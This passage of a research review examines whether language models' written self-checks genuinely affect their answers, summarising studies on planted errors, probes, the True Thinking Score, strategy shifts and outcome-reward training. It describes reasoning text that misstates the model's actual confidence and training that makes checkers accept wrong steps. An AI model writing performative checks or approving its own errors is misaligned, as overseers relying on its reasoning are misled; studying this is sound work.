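It is unclear why the distilled models so rarely wrote out corrections to these errors when similar models expressed doubt in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues. One possible reason is that GPT-5 wrote the text containing the error in the experiment by Phan and colleagues, whereas the models in the other experiment were mostly continuing their own reasoning. The paraphrasing result shows that a model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so text with few expressions of doubt may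 lead to fewer checks.

### A model's own errors

The models in these experiments often recovered from errors planted by others but were much worse at recovering from their own. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, at most 1.9% of all responses reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning and then gave a right final answer. These made up 0% to 11% of the responses with wrong conclusions, depending on the model and the problems. The comparison covers only recovery after the reasoning has ended, but that is the kind of recovery that was common with planted errors.

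Tsui similarly found that when a user's message contained errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared.

A planted error is often one the model would not have made, such as a wrong sum in the middle of sound work. The model's own errors tend to come from beliefs or methods that it will use again when it checks. The check that 222 is a multiple of 30 failed because it relied on the same incomplete rule as the solution. Tests with planted errors can therefore show that checks are sensitive to some mistakes, but they probably overestimate how many of the model's own mistakes the checks will catch.

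Studies that examine only wrong responses undercount successful corrections. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 responses with wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. But that sample excluded any response in which the model had repaired its error and reached the right answer.

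## Whether the model has already settled on its answer when it checks

Checks rarely change an answer, and one reason may be that the model has settled on it before checking. Text such as "let me reconsider" would then express doubt that is absent from the model's internal state, and would mislead anyone who reads it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Even so, the check may not be performative, because a model can be nearly certain of an answer and still drop it when a check reveals a mistake.

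### Three ways to find when an answer is fixed

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to find the point at which a model's answer is fixed. Each method uses the beginning of a response to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. All the questions were multiple choice with four options.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Here it gives a probability for each of the four answer options. Probes that read one token at a time matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 32% of the time, barely better than chance. The team therefore used a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most heavily. Averaged over all points in the responses, it matched the final answer 88% of the time. But a probe can find information that the model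 doesn't use, so a correct prediction does not prove that the model has settled on an answer.

In forced answering, the model itself supplies the prediction. The researchers cut the reasoning off, insert the marker that ends it and the opening of an answer, then read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. But the interruption is artificial, and Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models handle it badly.

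The last method uses only the written text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and either names the option the first model seems likely to choose or replies "N/A". It is instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so its predictions come somewhat late by design.

If the probe and the forced answer match the final answer long before this monitor can identify it, the text lags behind the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model is already confident in its answer but the text does not show it. This does not imply that the model would have ignored an error.

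### Easy questions and hard ones

The team applied the methods to DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, using questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a broad exam-style benchmark, and most of its questions need recall more than calculation. GPQA Diamond is the set of difficult science questions.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For one question, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned option B a probability of over 90% as soon as the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy started much lower for every method and rose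 gradually.

To summarise the difference, the team measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of a response and compared the slopes:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

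If the length of a response runs from 0 to 1, a value of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose about 42 percentage points more than the probe's over the response, mainly because the probe had little room to improve. The value does not measure a constant gap, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.012 on GPQA Diamond therefore means that the text and the internal signal improved at the same pace, but the model may still have settled on some answers early. At the beginning of the reasoning on those questions, either the probe or the forced answer already matched the final answer in about 60% of cases, compared with 44% expected from two independent guesses. GPT-OSS scored 0.227 on the same questions, about half its score on MMLU-Redux, so its mismatch was smaller on harder questions but still present.

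The probe was also weaker on GPQA Diamond, averaging 68% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, because the team had trained it only on MMLU-Redux. A weak probe will miss some cases where the model settles on its answer early. But forced answering, which needs no training, ordered the two sets of questions the same way, so the contrast between them is probably real.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a larger one can recall. For smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final answer less accurately at the start of an MMLU-Redux response. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

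The team also tried stopping a response as soon as the probe was confident. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used half as many tokens. Most of the text after those points was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right. The lost 3% suggests that some of it was useful, although part of the loss may come from errors by the probe, which supplied the answer in place of the model.

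Boppana and colleagues link the mismatch to outcome reward, which gives a model reason to keep its reasoning relevant and mostly accurate, but no reason to be brief or to state an early conclusion. This is their interpretation, since they did not compare a model before and after training.

### Reconsidering while confident

A model can reason at length on an easy question without checking its answer, so the team looked separately at turning points. The monitor labelled each step, roughly a paragraph, as a reconsideration ("let me reconsider"), a realisation, an explicit correction of earlier work, or none of these. The team then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. On MMLU-Redux, these were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses.

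Turning points occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in the always-confident responses and 4.5 times in the others. For GPT-OSS, they occurred 5.3 times per 100 steps in the always-confident responses and 9.6 times in the others. The team concludes that turning points are genuine when they appear.

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes a stronger claim, that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. But the rates for always-confident responses and the rest differ only by a factor of about two. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that the always-confident responses contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the turning points. The remaining responses did not all contain a large shift either, since one in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout would also be in that group.

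The rate of turning points differed as much between the two models as between the two groups. GPT-OSS had more turning points per step when it was always confident than DeepSeek-R1 had when it was not. GPT-OSS writes fewer steps per response, and if those steps are longer, that would explain some of the gap. Apart from that, the amount of reconsidering in a text depends at least as much on which model wrote it as on how confident the model was.

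Some of the difference between the groups also follows from how the team defined them. If a reconsideration lowers the probe's reading below 90%, the response no longer counts as always confident, so the always-confident group can contain only reconsiderations that did not have this effect. Hard questions could also lower confidence and prompt more talk of reconsidering, even if no particular "wait" reflects a change of belief.

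The order of events within a response would be better evidence. If a check finds an error, the model's confidence should shift after the check begins. The team looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading probability, and for turning points, such as reconsiderations, within ten steps of them. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one, while shifts were hardly more common after a reconsideration. This suggests that when the model writes "let me reconsider", it is reporting an internal change that has already happened.

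This pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before shifts in the main analysis, but a more detailed analysis found that reconsiderations followed shifts on MMLU-Redux, appearing in 59% of windows with a shift and 35% of those without one. The results also depended on the size of the shift and the length of the window. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between turning points and shifts, so their case that turning points are genuine rests on the comparison between whole responses.

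### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined commitment step by step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which token those activations make most likely. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. At each step, they compared this with whether the text so far had mentioned the correct answer, and counted the step as in agreement if both were true or both were false.

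Across seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps, ranging from 4% to 92% for individual pairs of model and benchmark. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were what the team calls confabulated steps, during which the answer's probability hardly changes. The team interprets these steps as text that continues after the model has committed to an answer.

These figures provide little evidence about checks made after a solution is finished. Once the text has mentioned the correct answer, every later step by a committed model counts as agreement, including any checking. The mismatches therefore come mostly from steps before the answer is written, while most of the checks that Kang and colleagues counted come after it.

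The confabulated steps probably don't all follow a commitment, either. A step counts as confabulated if it is a mismatch and the probability changes by less than 0.02. That includes steps where the text had already given the answer and the probability stayed flat at a low level. Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were counted as confabulated. Without that model, the share is still 56.5%. But the team also estimates that 85% of confabulated steps occur in responses where commitment did not come at least two steps before the written answer. That is hard to reconcile with long stretches of text written after an early commitment.

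The logit lens tracks only the correct answer, so it doesn't show when the model has settled on a wrong one. It may also reflect the token the model is about to write more than the solution. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 while the lens put the probability of that answer at zero. The probability jumped to one only when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16.

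The signal seems to affect the output. Erasing the answer's direction from the activations switched up to 55% of responses between right and wrong. But this was the largest effect in a search over several layers and erasure strengths, and it came from only 20 questions. In some cases the erasure did more general damage, leaving the model repeating fragments of words.

Li and colleagues also offer two tests of whether the confabulated steps have any effect. In the first, the committed answer never changed during any of 1,704 such steps in 314 responses. They argue that genuine verification would have led to at least some revisions. But they had selected these steps because the answer's probability hardly changed. A check that cut the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 would have fallen into another category, so the selection partly guaranteed the result. The committed answer could have changed only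 through a slow drift in probability over many steps.

In the other test, the team replaced a confabulated step in each of 1,733 responses with a passage of the same length from another response, then made the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby or random step instead lowered it by about two points. The content of the confabulated steps therefore mattered less on average than that of other steps, though the drop was small whichever step was replaced.

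The average also combines opposite effects on different tasks. Replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking objects as people swap them. In a related experiment, the team cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step or at a neighbouring one. Cutting at the confabulated step gave better results on several tasks with simple answers but made no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond.

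Even if replacing a check with irrelevant text had no effect on the final answer, that would not show the check was performative. When a sound check on a right answer is replaced, the solution before it still supports that answer.

In the study, confabulated steps made up 53.0% of mismatches for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 57.9% for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 32 billion parameters, their share fell from 57.6% to 37.4% with distillation. Confabulated steps were therefore common even without DeepSeek's reasoning training, and distillation did not consistently increase their share. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of outcome reward.

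### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the True Thinking Score, which measures a step's influence on the answer twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. This allows for the possibility that a check and the original solution each support the answer. If the model uses a check, the check should help preserve the right answer when the earlier steps contain errors.

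Let $s$ be the step and $C$ the steps before it, and let $s'$ and $C'$ be altered versions. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model gives after its full, unaltered reasoning. The researchers force an answer immediately after the step and record the probability of $y^*$ in all four combinations. The score is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\bigr| + \bigl|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\bigr|\Bigr)$$

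They alter a step by raising or lowering the numbers in it by 1, 2 or 3. If a step has no numbers, they delete it.

Suppose altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the solution is intact, but from 0.70 to 0.10 when the solution contains errors. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.01 and 0.60, which is 0.305. Measuring only with the solution intact would give 0.01 and make the check look useless.

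Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and most steps scored close to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steps averaged about 0.03 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. Low scores were also common in the largest model, the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, where over 30% of steps on MATH scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering the step changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

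A step can be essential and still score near zero, in which case the team would call it decorative. Early in a long problem, the model cannot yet give its eventual answer if forced to stop, so the probability of $y^*$ is close to zero in all four combinations, even if the step sets up the equation that the rest of the solution depends on. Later steps tend to score higher, which fits this explanation. Low scores on hard problems therefore do not contradict the gradual progress that Boppana and colleagues found there, because an answer can emerge over many steps, few of which have a large immediate effect.

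Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. About 12% of the distilled Qwen model's self-verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The other checks may also have had little influence, since 0.005 is a very low threshold. These figures support the claim that some checks have almost no direct effect on the answer, but not that most do.

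One low-scoring check comes from a problem about cutting the corners off a square to leave a regular octagon. The model works out the side length as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute 10√2 − 10 more accurately", uses more digits of √2 and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005. Because the check takes 10√2 − 10 as given, it could only have caught a mistake in the final subtraction or rounding, even if the model had relied on it.

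When the researchers altered the work before low-scoring checks like this one, the model in some cases gave a wrong answer even though the unaltered check still pointed to the right one. To try to make the model use the check, they subtracted the average activations of steps that scored zero from those of steps that scored at least 0.9, and added the difference to the model's activations during the check. At the most effective layer, this restored the right answer in about half of these cases.

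The result shows that the model could have used what the check contained. It is weaker evidence that the intervention made the model verify anything. The intervention also increased the model's attention to the affected text, and a correct check often states the correct answer, so the model may have copied the answer from the check.

The score also leaves out much of what a check normally does. A sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right" contains no numbers and may not change an answer the model is forced to give immediately afterwards, but it could lead the model to redo the calculation over the next ten lines, which the score does not measure. The researchers also kept the wording of each check fixed while they changed the earlier work, so they tested whether an existing check influences the answer, not whether the model would have written another check if the work had contained an error.

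### What early commitment shows

A model that has just finished a solution has usually settled on its answer by the time it starts to check, as a careful person would have. The important question is whether a mistake in the solution would have made the model doubt its answer.

Probes alone cannot show whether the model has already settled on its answer when it checks. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict the model's final answer, which comes after any checking. A confident prediction therefore means only that the checking is unlikely to change the answer, which is also true of a sound check on correct work.

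A working check can also leave very little trace in the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident, is right 95% of the time when it is this confident, and makes a check that catches half of all mistakes without raising false alarms. The check finds a mistake in 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of cases. In the other 97.5% it finds nothing, and the model's confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.974$$

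This is an increase of only 2.4 percentage points. Spread evenly over two steps, it would fall below the 0.02 threshold that Li and colleagues use for negligible change. The probe would stay above 90% throughout, so the response could count as always confident. Nearly every use of this check would look like idle continuation, even though the check catches half of the errors.

A model sometimes changes its answer after a probe has predicted that answer with high confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer reached about 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the model's reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another answer. If the team had stopped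 reading when the probe reached 90%, they would have classed the answer as settled.

Prompting can also make a model change its answer. Li and colleagues took finished responses to 40 questions per benchmark and added an instruction to verify each step. On PrOntoQA, where they describe Llama-3.1-8B as already strongly committed to its answer, the model's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. The model changed answers despite this commitment, though mostly for the worse.

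Early commitment does show that the text is a poor record of the model's uncertainty. A model may write that it needs to recall a term when, if forced to answer at that point, it would already give its final answer. In that case, it has not used the paragraphs that follow to find the answer. If the settled answers are mostly right, checking them also has little effect on reward, so training could leave empty checks in place alongside working ones.

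In a direct test, researchers would use a probe to tell when the model was confident in its answer, then plant an error in the supporting work and let the model write its own check. If confidence in the faulty result fell and the check identified the mistake, the check would be real despite the early commitment. The check would be performative if the model confirmed the faulty result as readily as a sound one. The planted-error experiments by von Recum and colleagues come close to this test, but they did not select cases where the model had already settled on an answer or track its confidence with a probe. The silent recoveries found by Phan and colleagues suggest that the model might also approve the mistake in its written check and still give the right answer, in which case the check would still be performative.

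## What changes in checking and reasoning during outcome-only training

Researchers have to measure the same model before, during and after training to find out whether outcome reward changes how well its checks work. In the comparisons described so far, first answers improved much more than the gain from checking did. The outcome-only models in *Trust, But Verify* solved more problems but did not clearly get better at judging their own work.

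### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and sampled their responses every 50 steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, on cryptic crossword clues and on Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way of a target car. They trained two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics only. In total they collected more than a million responses.

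GPT-4o then looked for shifts, places where a response switches from one approach to another. A response counted only if it contained both a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and a change of approach. This is a much narrower category than text that checks an answer, since a model can confirm its answer without changing its approach. This method found a shift in at most 5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, although Kang and colleagues counted about three checks per response in a later version of that model.

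Across the trained models, 6.31% of responses contained a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent during training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for responses without one. The paper concludes that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for the model to correct itself.

Most of the gap between 2.57% and 16.44% comes from pooling three very different tasks:

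| Task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed its approach. If shifts had made no difference within any task, the pooled accuracies would still have been about 5% and 16%.

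The mathematics results are more informative. Responses with a shift were 18 percentage points less accurate than those without one, and about 8 points less accurate when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem. Some of the remaining deficit may arise because models change their approach when an attempt is already going badly. On crosswords, the advantage in the table was no longer distinguishable from zero when responses to the same puzzle were compared. Another analysis in the paper, with the same number of crossword responses, found a deficit of 6 points.

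Changes of approach did not become more helpful as training continued, as they should have if outcome reward selected for useful ones. At the highest sampling temperature, the accuracy gap stayed near zero or negative at every stage.

However, the models learned too little for this to be a strong test. Over 950 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 31% to 35%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than ten times as many steps, and its use of "wait" spiked only after step 8,000. In addition, the prompts for all the tasks encouraged reconsideration from the first step, which left less room for the habit to emerge later. The crossword prompt, for example, included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

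d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also searched for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. The earlier checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, had to fail the problem consistently and rarely shift while working on it. At a later checkpoint, responses with a shift then had to be right more often than its responses overall. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions, and chance could account for some of them. The team drew eight responses per problem and accepted any positive difference, so a single lucky success in a response with a shift could qualify.

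### Telling the model to reconsider

A shift in approach might help mainly when the model is unsure. The same study tested this using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In mathematics, shifts were less common when entropy was high. Among the most uncertain fifth of responses, those with a shift were 7 points less accurate than those without one, compared with 23 points among the other four-fifths. The 7-point gap was indistinguishable from zero after controlling for the problem and the stage of training. Shifts were therefore a weaker sign of error when the model was uncertain, but they still did not reliably help.

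The results were better when the researchers triggered the reconsideration themselves. After the model's first response, they queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. That gain is an average over all 320,000 mathematics responses, although the paper's introduction describes it as the effect of reconsidering under high entropy. The gain was larger among uncertain responses. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a point.

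The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It corrected about 23% of the wrong first answers ($d$) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones ($f$). At these rates, the net gain, $(1-p)d - pf$, is positive only when first-answer accuracy, $p$, is below about one half. The second pass helped here because two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, it would make a model with 80% first-answer accuracy considerably less accurate.

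The experiment shows that the models could solve problems they had failed, much as adding "Wait" helped Tsui's non-reasoning models recover from planted errors. It is less clear that the request to reconsider was responsible. The three other wordings the researchers tried also asked for reconsideration, so any added text that prompts more work might have had the same effect.

### When checking a step helps

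Checks in ordinary language are hard to score. Yu, Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small transformers, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles without any natural language. After each step, the model outputs a verdict on it, and if the verdict is negative, the model discards the step and tries again. The researchers could therefore count every mistaken verdict and measure how the same model scored with checking turned off.

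Retrying a whole answer helps if the model rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, and their theorem gives the same condition for single steps. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a proposed step is right, $e_-$ the chance that the model rejects a right step, and $e_+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The model keeps proposing steps until it accepts one, so the chance that the accepted step is right is

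$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

This is greater than $\mu$ exactly when $e_- + e_+ < 1$, which even a poor checker can achieve. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the model rejects 30% of right steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Then 87.5% of accepted steps are right. On a problem with five steps, where one accepted mistake makes the answer wrong, checking raises accuracy from 33% to 51%.

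The theorem assumes that the model can make as many attempts as it needs. On average, each accepted step takes

$$\frac{1}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

proposals, or about 1.6 in the example. A model that rejects many right steps may reach its limit before it finishes the problem. Accepting wrong steps, by contrast, makes the response shorter. When the number of steps is limited, false rejections can therefore cost more reward than the theorem suggests.

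### What training does to the verdicts

Yu, Xia and colleagues first taught the models to check steps by having them imitate an expert program's correct verdicts. They then applied GRPO with outcome reward, which trained both the steps and the verdicts. The table gives results before and after GRPO for multiplication problems whose larger factor had six to eight digits. Some models gave one verdict on the whole step, and others gave one on each part of it. The last column is accuracy with checking switched on minus accuracy with it off.

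| Model size and verdict | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Gain from checking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million, whole step | 23.6% → 1.8% | 2.4% → 55.5% | 5.3 → 3.4 |
| 4 million, each part | 25.1% → 5.0% | 3.3% → 24.2% | 4.2 → 1.3 |
| 16 million, whole step | 13.9% → 1.1% | 1.4% → 9.3% | 11.5 → 5.9 |
| 16 million, each part | 7.0% → 3.1% | 2.5% → 25.2% | 10.5 → 1.5 |

In all four cases, GRPO made the model reject fewer correct steps and accept more wrong ones. The team calls this an "optimistic bias". It attributes this to the harm false rejections cause, and notes that a model can become more lenient by adjusting only a few parameters in its output layer. Getting better at finding errors would require much more extensive changes.

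A checker could become more lenient and also judge better. A simple test is whether the sum of its two error rates falls. The sum fell from about 15 to 10 percentage points for the larger model with whole-step verdicts and barely changed for the smaller model with verdicts on each part. It rose from 26 to 57 points for the smaller model with whole-step verdicts, and from about 10 to 28 for the larger model with verdicts on each part.

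Checking also contributed less after training, partly because there were fewer mistakes to repair. But in three of the four cases, checking repaired a smaller share of the remaining errors too. For the larger model with verdicts on each part, that share fell from 31% to 6%. In the fourth case, it rose from 12% to 13%.

These results come close to the before-and-after test needed to evaluate the sceptical view, and they mostly favour that view. A check that accepts every step is performative by definition, and training moved the verdicts towards accepting every step. The results also include a case in which a demanding check receives less reward than a lenient one, as expected from the calculation with logits. However, the models also proposed better steps after training, so the remaining mistakes may have been harder to notice. Only a test with the same errors before and after training would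 rule this out.

### How often the model checks

The same study contains some of the best evidence for the selection view. In another version, the model could leave its verdict blank and move on. When the researchers sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.25, GRPO made the 4-million-parameter model check its multiplication much more often, especially on hard problems. At a temperature of 1, the model still rarely checked. The researchers suggest that rejecting a step helps more when the next attempt is likely to differ.

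They then controlled the quality of the checks by replacing the model's verdict, whenever it chose to check, with one from an expert program to which they had added errors at fixed rates. The program accepted 10% of wrong steps in both conditions, but rejected 10% of right steps in one and 40% in the other. With 10% rejected, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps after 25 passes of GRPO through the training data, while with 40% rejected, it stopped checking.

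The two conditions differed only in the quality of the verdicts, so that quality must have caused the difference in frequency. Outcome reward can therefore reinforce checking because the checking works. The worse verdicts still met the theorem's condition, since 0.4 and 0.1 add up to less than 1, and they would have raised accuracy if the model had unlimited attempts. Training removed them anyway, probably because the needless retries used up the model's steps.

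Together, the two experiments separate how often a model checks from how well it checks. Outcome reward adjusted the frequency of checking to its usefulness, but when training could also change the verdicts, it mostly made them more lenient. A reasoning model could similarly learn to check often while its checks are useful, then gradually learn to approve more of what it checks. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, because the small models had to redo a rejected step from scratch, could not explain why a step was wrong, and began GRPO with checks learned from correct labels.

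### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

If a model's answer does not depend on its reasoning at all, then it does not depend on the checks in that reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured this dependence before and after outcome-reward training on 40 tasks from a collection of puzzles and exercises called ReasoningGym. Their first metric, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), formalises the truncation test described earlier. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the reasoning, $p_T$ the probability the model gives its answer after all of them, and $p_k$ the probability it gives the same answer if forced to stop after $k$ tokens. Then

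$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr)$$

A Bernoulli distribution describes a single yes-or-no event, in this case whether the model gives that answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose $p_T$ is 0.95. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.90 when it starts to reason, the divergence at that point is about 0.005, using natural logarithms. If the starting probability is 0.10, the divergence is about 0.43. If the probability stays at 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.215. If it jumps after a fifth of the reasoning, CIR is about 0.086.

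This makes CIR a poor measure of checks that follow a solution, because both sound and empty checks lower it once the answer is settled. But longer checking probably does not explain most of the drops in CIR in this study, because CIR tended to rise on tasks where the reasoning got longer.

The second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer and give the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A low score is a good sign that the text is vague, though text with missing steps can still score high.

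In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, SR followed much the same pattern as CIR. SR fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and CIR on 19, and both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that began with a low score rarely improved, and a task's SR before training predicted its SR afterwards fairly well (rank correlation 0.62). This fits the view that outcome reward mainly works with habits the model already has.

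In one task, the model applies a series of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a small grid of numbers. After training, it was more accurate, but its reasoning often shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions, with none of the intermediate grids. But on geometry problems, training led the model to calculate slopes and intersections explicitly, and both metrics rose.

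Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy on only some tasks. On tasks where the reasoning model finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than a model trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The study did not separate checks from the rest of the reasoning, so it doesn't show how often the models wrote checks on these tasks or whether they responded to errors.

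### A truncation test with the opposite result

More recently, Sullivan and Koller found in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that small models did use their reasoning after outcome-reward training. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using either outcome reward or imitation of worked solutions, and repeated each run with five random seeds. When they cut the reasoning off at successive points, the probability of the final answer kept rising as the model received more of the text, except in one group of Gemma models trained by imitation.

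They also replaced each response's reasoning with text of similar length that the model had written for a different question. In the models trained with outcome reward, the probability of the original answer fell, by an average of 0.90 in one Qwen run and 0.34 in one Gemma run. The answer therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, not just on having more tokens to compute with.

The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they tested, which may explain their different results. A model this small probably cannot do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down, whereas Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues included many puzzles that their model could learn to answer directly. Even so, they found that CIR rose on some mathematical tasks. They asked whether the influence of the reasoning grew during training. Sullivan and Koller tested whether the trained models used their reasoning,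 but did not run the same test on the base models. Together, the results suggest that outcome-trained models use written steps when the task requires them and may ignore them when it doesn't.

The two tests on the arithmetic problems provide little evidence about checking. The responses were at most 256 tokens long, and the examples are short calculations that the model does not recheck. The last calculation usually gives the answer, so the answer's probability would rise near the end even if the model only copied that result.

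The paper is mainly about language drift, in which the reasoning text gradually departs from normal human language. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome reward sets no limit on this drift, because a model can change its reasoning text in any way that leaves its answers equally good. Imitation training does set a limit, because it penalises text that is too unlike the training examples. The theorem does not establish how much drift occurs in practice.

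In the experiments, other language models were worse at guessing the final answer from partial reasoning by the Llama and Gemma models after outcome-reward training than after imitation. There was almost no difference for Qwen. One outcome-trained Llama model was asked how many jewels a person has if she has 2 fewer than someone with 25. It wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the right answer, 23. The model used its text, but the equation is wrong as written, since 2 - 25 is -23.

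Drift also makes it harder to compare counts of checking text before and after training. If training can change how a model uses ordinary words, "wait" may not mark the same behaviour at the end of a run as at the start.

### Making the reasoning matter more

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried two remedies for reasoning that has little influence. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both metrics had ended near zero and used OpenAI's o3-mini to write explanations as if for a student. They fine-tuned the model to imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these explanations, leaving out the final answers, then applied outcome reward as before.

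Without the explanations, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during training, and accuracy levelled off near 30%. With 64 explanations, CIR rose to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. With 512, SR reached about 0.75. The larger sets also raised final accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Even two or eight explanations kept the metrics from collapsing.

Both metrics continued to rise during the outcome-reward stage, when the model no longer had explanations to imitate. Outcome reward had previously weakened the influence of the reasoning, but here it strengthened that influence because the model started with steps that helped it reach the answer. This resembles the priming experiments with Llama on the Countdown puzzle, and it counts against the idea that outcome reward always leads to reasoning that doesn't affect the answer.

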